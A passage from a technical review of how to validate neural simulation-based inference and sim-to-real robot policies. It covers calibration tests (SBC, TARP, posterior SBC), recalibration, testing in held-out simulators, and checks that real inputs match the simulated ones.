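SBC ranks one number at a time. If the unknown has many components, a validator can instead measure how often a region of the posterior contains the true value, usually the smallest region that holds a set share of the reported probability, such as 90%. Finding that smallest region requires the network's probability density, which some generative networks can't supply, and the result depends on the scale used for the parameter. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives an example in which the smallest 95% region for θ runs from −1.95 to 1.95. The smallest 95% region for e^θ runs from 0.03 to 5.23, whereas converting the endpoints of the first region would give 0.14 and 7.02. A network could therefore look overconfident about R0 but not about its logarithm. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks of a single parameter, because it preserves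 their order.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposed Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), a test that needs only samples. For each simulated case, the validator picks a random reference point in parameter space and records f, the share of posterior samples that are closer to this point than the true value is. The coverage at level c is the share of cases in which f is less than c. If the posterior is exact, f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a plot of coverage against c follows the diagonal. TARP is in effect SBC with the distance to the reference point as the ranked quantity.

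Lemos and colleagues applied TARP to the reconstruction of a galaxy's image from light that another galaxy's gravity had distorted. The image had 256 unknown pixels. With 500 simulations and 1,000 samples for each, TARP's curve followed the diagonal for an exact sampler and departed from it for a slightly biased one. They also built a biased posterior that passes the test based on smallest regions, and TARP detected the bias.

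By the theorem behind TARP, the test proves a posterior accurate only if coverage is correct under every rule for placing the reference points, including rules that depend on the data. Lemos and colleagues describe the test as sufficient, but a validator will try only one or a few rules. In Lemos and colleagues' own experiments, a network that returned the prior passed when the reference points did not depend on the data and failed when each point lay near the first observation. SBC has the same weakness and the same remedy, which is to make the test depend on the data.

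TARP curves also need to be read differently from curves based on smallest regions. If the half-width network is tested with distant reference points, coverage is 26% at the 10% level and 74% at the 90% level, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) interprets a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence and one above it as underconfidence, which is right for smallest regions but not for TARP. The network in that study passed, so the mistake did no harm. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) also summarizes each TARP curve by its average distance from the diagonal, which is useful for ranking methods but doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

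### Testing near the observed data

Averaging over the whole prior can hide errors that affect only some data sets. A region of parameter values where the network fails may be too small to affect the histogram, or an opposite error elsewhere may cancel it. Someone who already has a real observation mostly wants to know whether the network works for data like that. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapted the test for this purpose:

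1. Draw a value θ′ from the network's posterior given the real observation.
2. Simulate a new data set at θ′.
3. Obtain the network's posterior given the real observation and the new data set together.
4. Record the rank of θ′ among samples from this second posterior, and repeat.

The proof is the same as before, except that the first posterior is now the prior. In the normal example, suppose the real observation is 1. The validator draws θ′ from N(0.5, 0.5), simulates y′ from N(θ′, 1), and compares θ′ with samples from the combined posterior, which should be N((1 + y′)/3, 1/3).

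Step 3 must include the real observation. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) showed that without it, even an exact method appears miscalibrated, because the simulated values come from the posterior while the inference still assumes the original prior. If the real observation is 0, "correcting" the exact posterior for this apparent miscalibration shrinks its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. Its 90% intervals would then contain the true value only about 85% of the time.

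Säilynoja and colleagues compared ordinary and posterior SBC on a model of 50 groups with five observations each. They wrote the model in two mathematically equivalent ways and fitted both with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws posterior samples by a long random walk. Ordinary SBC showed no noticeable problem with either version in 500 simulations. Posterior SBC showed that one version failed when the groups differed a lot and observations within a group hardly differed, and that the other failed when the reverse was true. The sampler's diagnostics had also given warnings in this case, but neural networks have no equivalent.

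Ordinary SBC can also indicate a problem that posterior SBC does not find near the real data, as it did for a predator-prey model fitted to records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920. The prior included many implausible populations that were difficult to fit. Posterior SBC avoided them and was faster as a result, taking 2.5 hours for 500 rounds, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

Posterior SBC may be unusable with some networks because the network must take the real and simulated data together as input. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore trained theirs on data sets of varying size. A network built for a single epidemic curve would need retraining on pairs of outbreaks with the same parameters.

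The first posterior comes from the network under test, so it may be wrong. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that this would normally produce non-uniform ranks, since a biased method is very unlikely to stay consistent when given more data. But a network that always returns the prior does stay consistent, and it would pass if the validator ranked only the parameters. Säilynoja and colleagues also rank the likelihood, which would detect such a network.

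### Overconfidence in practice

In 2021, many scientists were using inference networks, but it was unclear how often the networks' posteriors were too narrow. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested neural networks and older simulation-based methods on seven problems, which ranged from artificial exercises to modelling an epidemic on a grid and estimating the masses of colliding black holes. They used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations for training. For networks that can analyse any observation after a single training run, they trained five copies at each training-set size and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. Other methods must start again for each observation, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure for 300 observations where this was feasible.

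Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worst with few simulations, but using many did not reliably remove it. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave consistently higher coverage than single networks had on average, though some ensembles were still overconfident. The methods that start afresh for each observation tended to do worse, and evaluating one took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for a reusable network. The problems had at most three unknown parameters, so the study provides little direct evidence about larger problems, where Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse results.

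They argued that a posterior that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow, because wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research, while keeping an implausible one does much less harm. This makes sense for testing scientific theories. It is less convincing for a decision where both kinds of error do harm, such as whether to open an extra hospital ward, because an excessively wide forecast could lead the department to open wards it doesn't need.

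Later work reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Delaunoy, who co-wrote the 2021 study, describes balancing, a change to the training objective that favours posteriors that are calibrated or too wide. Balancing works less well with very few simulations, so for that case Delaunoy and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the network's weights instead of relying on one.

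They tested these networks on a cosmology problem for which 44,100 simulations had taken over 35 million hours of processor time. They used 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing. A single ordinary network could be overconfident when data were scarce, while the Bayesian version tended to be cautious. On other problems, Bayesian networks sometimes needed orders of magnitude more simulations to give equally informative answers. They also don't guarantee correct coverage, and small negative coverage errors still occurred.

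### Recalibration after a failed check

If a network fails, its developers can train it again with more simulations or a different design, or they can keep it and correct its output. Cai and colleagues propose multiplying the width of every posterior by one factor. For each simulated case, they divide the distance between the true value and the posterior mean by the reported standard deviation. The standard deviation of these ratios should be 1. For the half-width network it is 2, so doubling every posterior's width repairs the fault completely. Cai and colleagues tested this on the same normal model after making the posteriors three times too narrow. The method gave a factor of 3.08, and the corrected 90% intervals covered 90.9% of true values.

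Real errors are rarely so uniform. In a model of results from eight schools, a fast approximate algorithm produced posteriors about half as wide as those of a more reliable one, so doubling their width would have roughly closed the gap. The method widened them by a factor of 2.48 because they were also off-centre by varying amounts, and the extra width made up for that. The corrected intervals had about the right coverage on average, but their centres were still wrong.

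An average can also hide large differences between observations. Suppose a network reports half the correct standard deviation when y is positive and twice the correct one when y is negative. A single correction would widen every posterior by a factor of 1.46. Overall coverage of the 90% intervals would rise from 79% to 88%, close to the target. But coverage would be 77% for positive observations and nearly 100% for negative ones, so intervals for positive observations would still be too narrow.

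*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off using simulations that the network did not train on. The method gives each of these simulations a score, which is higher the less plausible the true parameter value is under the network's estimate. With 2,000 scores and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 1,801st smallest. The region for a new observation contains every parameter value that scores no higher than the cut-off. Such regions include the true value at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new case comes from the same distribution as the 2,000 simulations. This holds even if the network is poor, although the regions are then larger.

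One of their two variants sorts the simulations into groups in which the scores behave similarly and calculates a cut-off for each group, to make coverage right for particular kinds of observation. The other uses the network's posterior samples to put the scores for different observations on a common scale. With 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration, the two variants came closer to 90% coverage for individual observations than existing methods on eight of ten test problems. With 2,000 simulations in total, grouping did about as well as a single cut-off, probably because each group contained too few cases. Neither variant guarantees coverage for each observation, and Delaunoy cites a proof that no method can do so for rich kinds of data without assumptions about their distribution.

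### The shared assumption

All these tests and corrections take their true values from the simulator. Modrák and colleagues state that SBC cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the real data, and they recommend combining it with checks that can. Hermans and colleagues assumed that their simulators were correct.

The R0 network from the earlier worked example can therefore pass every test in this section. Even posterior SBC, which starts from the real outbreak, would then simulate only outbreaks with the simulator's fixed 5-day infectious period, and there would be nothing for recalibration to correct.

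## Testing the model in altered and independent simulators

A validator can test some of the simulator's assumptions without real data by running the model in altered versions of the simulator, with different friction, lighting or infectious periods, or in a second simulator that other people built. If the model's performance collapses, it depends on a detail that the developers may have got wrong.

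### Sampled ranges are claims about the world

Many developers already vary the simulator during training. In domain randomisation, they draw the simulator's settings at random across training runs. These settings may include mass, friction, textures, lighting, and the delay between a command and the movement. The policy has to work across the whole range, and the developers hope the real world will behave like another random draw.

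Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on two laboratory machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in every pole trial and all but two ball trials. Policies trained on randomised parameters transferred in most cases, but every policy showed a larger gap between simulation and hardware on the cart. The researchers attributed this to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear, which randomising the existing parameters does not add.

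In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the technique in more than 10,000 real trials. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They randomised the table height, camera position, background, lighting and clutter, then tested the policy on unseen variations in the simulator and on a real robot. The table shows the success rates.

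| Task | Fixed training, altered simulator | Fixed training, real robot | Randomised training, altered simulator | Randomised training, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 36% | 26.2% | 65% | 63.1% |
| Click a bell | 14% | 2.7% | 54% | 49.7% |
| Place an empty cup | 11% | 5.4% | 44% | 41.0% |
| Place two bottles | 19% | 1.5% | 52% | 23.8% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 17% | 0.0% | 49% | 11.5% |

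Randomisation helped on every task, and varying the table height or camera position generally helped more than varying the background or lighting. For three of the randomised policies, the result in the altered simulator was within five percentage points of the real result. For the hammer task, it was more than four times the real result. One possible reason is that hammering depends on grip and contact forces, which these alterations didn't change, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

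The sampled ranges therefore need checking. If developers sample floor friction between 0.4 and 1.0, someone has to measure the floors where the robot will work. With more parameters, it is more likely that at least one range is wrong. If each of ten ranges independently has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Sampling parameters independently can also make realistic combinations too rare. On a cold morning, a robot might have unusually stiff joints, a weak battery and a long delay, but if the simulator draws these three independently, only one training run in 1,000 has all of them in their worst tenth.

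Developers can't avoid the problem by making every range very wide. *ZEST* (2026), on athletic robots, warns that too much variability can make policies overly conservative or aggressive. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed within a 10 cm window. The best policy succeeded in 30% of real trials when the training positions also spanned 10 cm, 50% when they spanned 20 cm and 40% when they spanned 30 cm. Each figure comes from 10 trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% is a difference of one trial. The wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, which could explain some of the rise from 30% to 50%.

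Results from the real system can help set the ranges. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a method that trains a policy in simulation, measures its score on the real system and adjusts the ranges to raise that score. This improves the policy, but the chosen ranges are not measurements of the real system's properties, because a false friction value may work well by compensating for another error. The trials used to choose the ranges also can't provide a fair test of the final policy.

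An average over all the sampled conditions is not enough to evaluate a policy. A policy with 90% average success might succeed everywhere except on the most slippery tenth of floors, where it always falls. Muratore and colleagues varied one parameter at a time, such as ball mass, friction or delay, and ran each policy 360 times at every setting. Plotting performance against each parameter shows where it starts to drop. If that point lies just outside the sampled range, it matters a lot how accurately the range reflects real conditions.

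### The best of ten policies

Developers usually train several policies and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that ten policies each have a true success rate of 0.70 across all the conditions the simulator can produce, and that the developers test each policy on a separate random sample of 20 conditions. Some policies will get easier conditions by chance, so the highest of the ten scores will average 0.85 even though the policies are equally good. The probability that at least one policy scores 0.80 or more is 93%. With 100 such policies, the highest score would average 0.93.

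Muratore and colleagues call this the simulation optimisation bias. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over all conditions, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n sampled ones. The bias is

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ),

where each maximum is over all the candidate policies. It cannot be negative. The truly best policy is always among the candidates, so the highest sampled score is at least as high as that policy's sampled score, which on average equals its true score. Training has the same effect as picking from a list, because an optimiser in effect compares a huge number of policies on the conditions it has seen.

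Testing each policy on more conditions reduces the bias. With 200 conditions per policy instead of 20, the best of the ten would score about 0.75. A validator can remove the bias by running the chosen policy on conditions that played no part in training or selection. Using 1,000 such conditions would give a score within about 0.03 of 0.70.

Muratore and colleagues used the same idea to decide when to stop training. They train a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators, then train several reference policies on fresh sets, starting each from the candidate. If the references do much better than the candidate on their own sets, the candidate has probably adapted too closely to the conditions it was trained on. From these differences they calculate an upper confidence limit on how much performance the candidate loses. If the limit is too high, they start again with more simulators. This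 takes a lot of computing, because every round trains several policies only for comparison.

The guarantee covers only new draws from the same distribution of simulators. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the real system lies within that distribution, which nobody can ensure. Testing under fresh conditions therefore removes the selection bias but not errors that every version of the simulator shares, such as modeling limbs as rigid.

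### Running the model in a held-out simulator

To find flaws that a whole simulator shares, the validator needs one that doesn't have them. The test works like this:

1. Choose a second simulator with different code and, above all, different assumptions about the least certain mechanisms. List what the two have in common.
2. Match the inputs, so that each quantity means the same thing in both.
3. Run the trained model without changing it, over the second simulator's full range of settings as well as its defaults.
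4. Compare both the errors and the stated uncertainties with those in the original simulator, against a tolerance set in advance.
5. If the model fails, find out which inputs lie outside the range it saw in training, and repeat the comparison without those cases. Then vary one setting at a time to see which changes move the output.
6. If the developers use the findings to improve the model, test it in a third simulator, because the second is now part of its development.

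Cosmologists have applied this test more systematically than most. They want to estimate two numbers from the distribution of galaxies: Ωm, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ8, which measures how unevenly that matter is spread. Simulations can't resolve individual stars or black holes, so they use simplified rules for how exploding stars and black holes heat and expel gas, and these rules vary between research groups. The CAMELS project offers thousands of simulations in several suites, each built with a different model, so researchers can train a network on one suite and test it on another.

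A method that works in two simulators can still give biased results in a third. In *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* (2021), a network trained on maps of total mass from the IllustrisTNG suite was about as accurate on maps from the SIMBA suite, with average errors of 3.9% for Ωm and 2.6% for σ8. *The CAMELS project* (2023) tested a network of this kind on a third suite, ASTRID. The network still recovered Ωm, but its estimates of σ8 were biased.

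Networks that used galaxies instead of total mass did worse. *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022) reports that networks trained on either IllustrisTNG or SIMBA failed on the other, with estimates too high in one direction and too low in the other. SIMBA's catalogues contained about 1,200 galaxies on average, compared with 700 in IllustrisTNG. A network that used the internal properties of a single galaxy also failed outside the suite it was trained on, which *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022) attributes partly to how little the two suites' galaxies overlap. *Learning the Universe* (2024) found similar problems when using the brightness and colour of galaxies, and coarser versions of the data did not help.

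### Tracing a failure

In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) analysed such a failure. They applied a network trained on 1,024 IllustrisTNG catalogues, without retraining, to 201 simulations from a new suite with a different model of stellar explosions. The network used the galaxies' positions, velocities and number.

The original catalogues included every galaxy with at least 20 simulated star particles. In the new suite, the mass of a star particle varies from run to run, so the same rule would have selected galaxies of different sizes in different runs. Nagamine and colleagues therefore selected galaxies by mass to match the inputs.

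The table gives the root-mean-square errors and the average ratio of the squared error to the network's predicted variance. This ratio should average about 1 if the predicted uncertainties are right. These averages leave out a few extreme runs.

| Test cases | Error in Ωm | Error in σ8 | Squared error / stated variance, Ωm | Squared error / stated variance, σ8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG, held out | 0.035 | 0.093 | not listed here | not listed here |
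| New suite, all 201 runs | 0.132 | 0.124 | 30 | 25 |
| New suite, 155 runs within the training range | 0.053 | 0.107 | 4.6 | 22 |

Over all 201 runs, the network did no better than always guessing the average value. A ratio of 30 means its errors were typically more than five times its stated uncertainty. These errors could not be measured on real galaxies, because the true values are unknown.

Most of the error in Ωm came from 46 runs that contained more galaxies than any training example. Nagamine and colleagues looked at runs that differed only in a numerical setting that affects how many galaxies form. As the number of galaxies rose from 5,100 to 9,200, the network's estimate of Ωm fell from 0.34 to 0.31 and its estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, although the true values stayed the same. Far beyond the training range, the same response produced estimates of Ωm near 0.1 when the truth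 was between 0.35 and 0.5. The σ8 estimates were overconfident even within the training range, so the number of galaxies doesn't explain all of the network's problems.

The network's biases were small and its uncertainties nearly right across 27 runs at the new suite's default settings, so a validator who tested only those settings would have passed it.

This diagnosis suggests training on a wider range of outcomes, and some evidence supports this. In *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies* (2023), networks trained on SIMBA or IllustrisTNG were accurate on their own suites but not on the others, while one trained on ASTRID transferred well. Nagamine and colleagues note that the number of galaxies per catalogue varied by far the most in ASTRID, from about 30 to 5,000. However, this evidence comes from only one successful suite, which may differ from the others in more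 than its range.

### A second physics engine

Robot developers often run a simpler version of this test before they risk the hardware. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies trained in Nvidia's Isaac Sim and then tried in Gazebo, a simulator that connects directly to the software that runs many real robots. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) includes a similar check for two humanoid robots. The check uses the same observation and control code as the real robot, so it can also catch mistakes in that code, such as a joint angle with the wrong sign.

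A second engine can catch policies that exploit quirks of the first, such as the way it calculates contact between a foot and the floor. Singh's check of walking policies in a separate physics model, described earlier, is an example. *GBC* (2025) reports that a humanoid policy trained in Isaac Sim also worked in the physics engine MuJoCo, and takes this as confirmation that the policy had not overfitted to Isaac Sim. The result is reasonable evidence that the policy does not rely on quirks of Isaac Sim, but it does not rule out errors that both engines share. For example, if both engines load a robot description that gives the wrong mass for a leg, the policy can still work in both. Only paired trials, which run the same policy from the same starting state in simulation and on the real robot, can show how well either engine predicts the real robot's behavior.

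The second engine also stops being an independent test once developers train or repair the policy in it. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the developers trained a behaviour in Nvidia's IsaacLab, then trained a policy to imitate it in a MuJoCo model that they had validated against the hardware. This is a sensible way to build a controller, but the policy's success in MuJoCo then partly reflects its training there. *SimEX* (2026) shows how quickly a test can lose its independence. A coding agent developed robot skills in one simulator and had to make them work in another that stood in for the physical robot. On a barcode-scanning task, the success rate began near zero but rose sharply after one attempt and one repair. Only the initial score, recorded before the repair, was an independent test of the skills.

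### Simulators with common ancestors

Two simulators may agree because both are right or because both inherited the same mistake. Nagamine and colleagues point out that the codes behind SIMBA and ASTRID descend from a program called GADGET-3. The rules for expelling gas in IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID are similar in structure, and modellers tuned all three to match similar observations. The new suite differs more in how it treats exploding stars, but its code builds on the successor to GADGET-3.

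Passing a test in a second simulator is stronger evidence that a policy works when the two simulators share fewer errors. Suppose that half of the policies that reach this stage would work in the real world, and that 90% of those pass in the second simulator. If 30% of the bad policies also pass, a pass raises the probability that a policy works from 50% to 75%. If the simulators share most of their errors and 80% of the bad policies pass, the probability rises only to 53%. Climate scientists face the same problem of shared errors when they use one climate model as a stand-in for reality.

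Different assumptions therefore matter more than different code. The R0 network from the earlier worked example would pass in an independently written epidemic simulator that also fixed the infectious period at 5 days, but would fail in a copy of its training simulator where only that period was changed, to 10 days.

Comparing only totals can also hide differences between simulation suites. At one setting, the new galaxy suite matched the total number of galaxies in IllustrisTNG to within 2%, but only because an excess of small galaxies offset a shortage of 15–60% among larger ones.

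A failure is usually more informative than a pass, because it shows that the model relies on something that differs between the two simulators. It doesn't show which simulator is wrong. The developers may be able to find out by measuring the quantity that differs, or they can train on both versions and accept a less precise model.

### Whether a more detailed simulator helps

Developers often respond to a failed test by making the simulator more realistic. *Requirements for Numeric Models as Sources of Synthetic Data* (2026) examined whether this is worth the effort in deep drawing, a process in which a punch presses sheet metal into a cup. The researchers built three simulations of increasing complexity and used the simulated force on the punch to train networks to recognise faults and differences in shape. They compared the results with measurements from real production.

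Networks trained on the simplest version of the simulation reliably classified simulated failures such as material damage, but transferred only partly to real data. The two more complex versions took more computing but captured the effects of earlier processing steps and matched the real signals better. Networks trained on simulated data still relied on different sections of the force curve from those trained on real data. Comparing these sections is a useful check, because a network may classify simulated parts correctly by using a feature that real parts lack.

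Adding detail to a simulator helps in some cases but not others. In *Find the Fruit* (2025), a policy for reaching fruit hidden by leaves succeeded in up to 86.7% of real trials after training with realistic textures and lighting, while one trained with flat textures failed to transfer. But *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) found that removing some realism improved physical robots' performance, and that overly complex simulations could make learning harder without improving transfer. Jin and colleagues saw little gain from better image rendering beyond a medium setting. *Towards hybrid and explainable data-driven models for forming processes*, a review of 56 publications, recommends matching the detail to the task rather than maximising realism.

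A robotic ultrasound experiment shows that a simulator can produce realistic images and still train policies that fail on a real robot. Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer...*, trained policies to move a probe to a target view using only simulated images, then tested them on an artificial body. They distorted how the simulated anatomy changed as the probe moved, while keeping individual images about equally realistic. The policies succeeded in 99–100% of simulated trials at every level of distortion. On the real robot, they succeeded in 100 of 100 trials with a distortion of about 4.5 mm, 73 with 5 mm, 2 with 5.5 mm and none with 7.5 mm.

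Their theory helps explain the sudden drop. Suppose that in the simulator each movement reduces the probe's distance from the target to 80% of what it was. A mismatch that grows with the size of the movement raises this percentage. At 90%, a starting error of 100 mm still shrinks to about 12 mm after 20 movements, but at 105% it grows to 265 mm. A constant error in the images mainly leaves the probe slightly off target, as long as the percentage stays below 100%.

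Qian and colleagues estimated the mismatch by comparing how simulated and real images changed with movement. A lower value usually meant better transfer within each series of distortions, but the value alone was not enough to predict success. One distorted simulator scored 133 and gave 100 successes out of 100, while another, with random noise that changed from frame to frame, scored 51 and gave only 55.

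## Checking whether real inputs resemble the simulated ones

Altering a simulator tests only the assumptions that somebody thought to alter. Real inputs can expose others, and validators often have such inputs long before anyone knows the right answers. A health department has an outbreak's first case counts within days, but it may never learn the true R0. If those counts look unlike anything the simulator produced, the inference network has to extrapolate, and its answer deserves suspicion. *Simulation-Based Inference: A Practical Guide* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) describes four checks for this mismatch. The two that need the least computation don't involve the network, so developers can run them before training it.

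### Summaries and densities

The easiest check compares summary statistics, such as an outbreak's growth rate, peak and total number of cases. The validator calculates them for, for example, 1,000 simulated outbreaks, draws a histogram of each statistic, and marks the real value on it. One simple rule is to raise an alarm when the real value falls outside the middle 95% of the simulated ones. If the simulator is right, a single statistic gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 20 independent statistics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

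Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, use simulations to correct for running many tests, which works even when the tests are correlated. For each simulated data set, they calculate a p-value for every test (the share of simulations with a more extreme result) and keep the smallest. They flag the real data set only if its smallest p-value is lower than those of 95% of the simulated data sets. With 20 independent tests, this lowers the cut-off for each one from 0.05 to about 0.0026.

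Plotting a separate histogram for each summary statistic can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two statistics each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the simulator, with a correlation of 0.95, and the real data give 1.5 and −1.5. Neither value is unusual alone, but their difference is 9.5 times its standard deviation in the simulator.

A density check can detect such combinations. The developers fit a flexible probability density to the simulated data and evaluate it at the real observation. Deistler and colleagues consider the simulator likely to be wrong if this density is exceptionally low compared with those of the training samples, but they give no cut-off. The p-value of Anau Montel and colleagues provides one. The developers score 1,000 fresh simulations and raise an alarm if the real observation would rank among the lowest 50. This gives a 5% false-alarm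 rate, provided the real cases follow the simulator's whole distribution, including its prior.

Looking only for low densities can miss faults. Suppose each simulated input consists of 200 readings of pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A dead sensor that reports 200 zeros gets the highest possible density, though the simulator would practically never produce that input. Raising an alarm for the lowest 25 and the highest 25 ranks would catch this fault and keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

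### Comparing internal representations

Fitting a density gets harder when the inputs are images or long series. Many inference networks first compress each input into a shorter list of numbers, and Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, compare real and simulated inputs in this compressed form. During training, they push the compressed simulations towards a standard normal distribution, so that unfamiliar inputs should stand out. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

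MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are compressed real inputs, y and y′ are compressed simulated ones, and k is a similarity score that is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. The formula compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between the groups. With a suitable k, it gives 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The test has four steps:

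1. Compress a large set of simulated inputs and the N real ones, and calculate the MMD between them.
2. Draw N fresh simulated inputs, calculate their MMD from the large set, and repeat this many times.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the repeated values as the threshold, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.
4. Raise an alarm if the real inputs exceed it.

Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a detailed model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, then ran it on data from versions of the model that each lacked one component. The table gives the share of cases in which the test raised an alarm.

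| Component missing from the test data | 1 time series | 2 time series | 5 time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | nearly 100% |
| Reporting of cases | 78.9% | 80.4% | nearly 100% |
| Stage for carriers of the infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | nearly 100% |

The test did not flag the actual German case reports from 1 March to 21 April 2020, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that their model was well specified for this period. The evidence seems weaker than their conclusion suggests, because there was only one German time series, and the test had failed to detect the missing carrier stage 37% of the time when given a single series.

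### Estimating the evidence

The evidence is the probability density that the simulator gives to the observed data d, averaged over its prior. It is the quantity that the density check approximates, but a validator can calculate it more accurately if the simulator has a computable likelihood. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, did this for black-hole mergers. They draw n parameter values θᵢ from the network's posterior q and give each a weight

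wᵢ = p(d | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | d).

The average weight estimates the evidence. If the network's posterior is exact, all the weights are equal. The sample efficiency,

ε = (Σwᵢ)² / (n Σwᵢ²),

is then 1, and it falls as the weights become more uneven. The standard error of the logarithm of the evidence is √((1 − ε)/(nε)), or about 0.01 with 100,000 samples and an efficiency of 10%.

A validator could set a threshold for the evidence by also calculating it for many simulated data sets, but this can be slow. Dax and colleagues instead used low efficiency as a warning sign, without a fixed false-alarm rate. The median efficiency over 42 real events was 10.9% with one model of the gravitational waves and 4.4% with another. It fell to about 0.001% on a recording that contained only a burst of detector noise. But it was also low for some events near the edge of the mass range used in training, so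 Dax and colleagues call it a useful heuristic.

Low efficiency means the network's posterior differs from the exact posterior under the simulator. Reweighting the samples can correct this, but if the simulator is wrong, the exact posterior may also be wrong.

### Ordinary-looking inputs from a wrong simulator

*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main limit of all these checks with a two-dimensional picture. A shaded region marks the data that the simulator can produce, and contours mark the data that the real world produces. The two overlap only partly, so the simulator is wrong. A real observation outside the shaded region proves this, because no setting of the simulator could have produced it, but an observation inside the region could have come from either process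 and so proves nothing. If the analyst keeps only one coordinate, both observations fall within the simulated range, and neither shows that the simulator is wrong.

The edge of the region is uncertain because the analyst has only a finite number of simulations, but the choice of summary matters more. Pierre and colleagues found that a real galaxy survey lay clearly outside the simulated data along the last three principal components, which are normally the directions in which the data vary least. An analyst simplifying the data would usually drop these components first.

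The R0 network from the earlier worked example is a case of this. The real outbreak, which has a 10-day infectious period, grows at 0.1 per day, as many simulated ones do, so none of the four checks flags it.

A second summary, the final share of the population infected, could expose the error. In the SIR model, an epidemic with an R0 of 1.5 eventually infects 58% of the population, and one with an R0 of 2.0 infects 80%. The simulator can produce a growth rate of 0.1 or a final share of 80%, but never both in the same outbreak. A scatter plot of the two summaries would reveal a real outbreak with both values, which separate histograms would miss, but only after the epidemic was over.

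Making the simulator more flexible could then hide the error again. Suppose the authorities detect half of all infections, so the reported total is 40% of the population. If the simulator allows the detected share to vary, an outbreak with an R0 of 1.5 and a detected share of 68% gives the same growth rate and reported total. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise reports that misspecification is harder to detect when a model has many parameters to estimate.

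### Alarms that may not matter

The opposite mistake is to reject a network because of a difference that doesn't affect its answer. With enough data, a test will detect almost any difference, even a tiny offset in a sensor the network doesn't use.

Schmitt and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that estimated the centre of 100 points in a plane. When the network compressed each data set to two numbers, just enough for the task, the MMD test missed both a wrong noise level and contaminated data, but the estimates lost little accuracy. With four numbers, the test detected both faults, and the estimates became less accurate. The extra numbers probably carried the unfamiliar features into both the test and the estimates.

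In another experiment, a larger MMD did go with a larger error. The network inferred the parameters of a model of human decision times. Replacing 10% of the responses with fast guesses raised the MMD from 0.45 to 2.68 and the posterior error from 0.25 to 2.66. Very slow responses raised them only to 1.18 and 0.55. But Schmitt and colleagues measured this error against a reference posterior from the same flawed model, so it reflects the network's extrapolation error rather than its distance from the truth.

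Pierre and colleagues train several networks that do about equally well on simulated validation data, then give all of them the real observation. They measure how much the resulting posteriors differ, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs, and compute the same measure on validation simulations for reference. For the galaxy survey, the posteriors differed substantially, which suggested that the data were unlike the simulations in a way that affected the answers. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every well-trained R0 network would give the same wrong answer of 1.5.

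### Discarding what the simulator gets wrong

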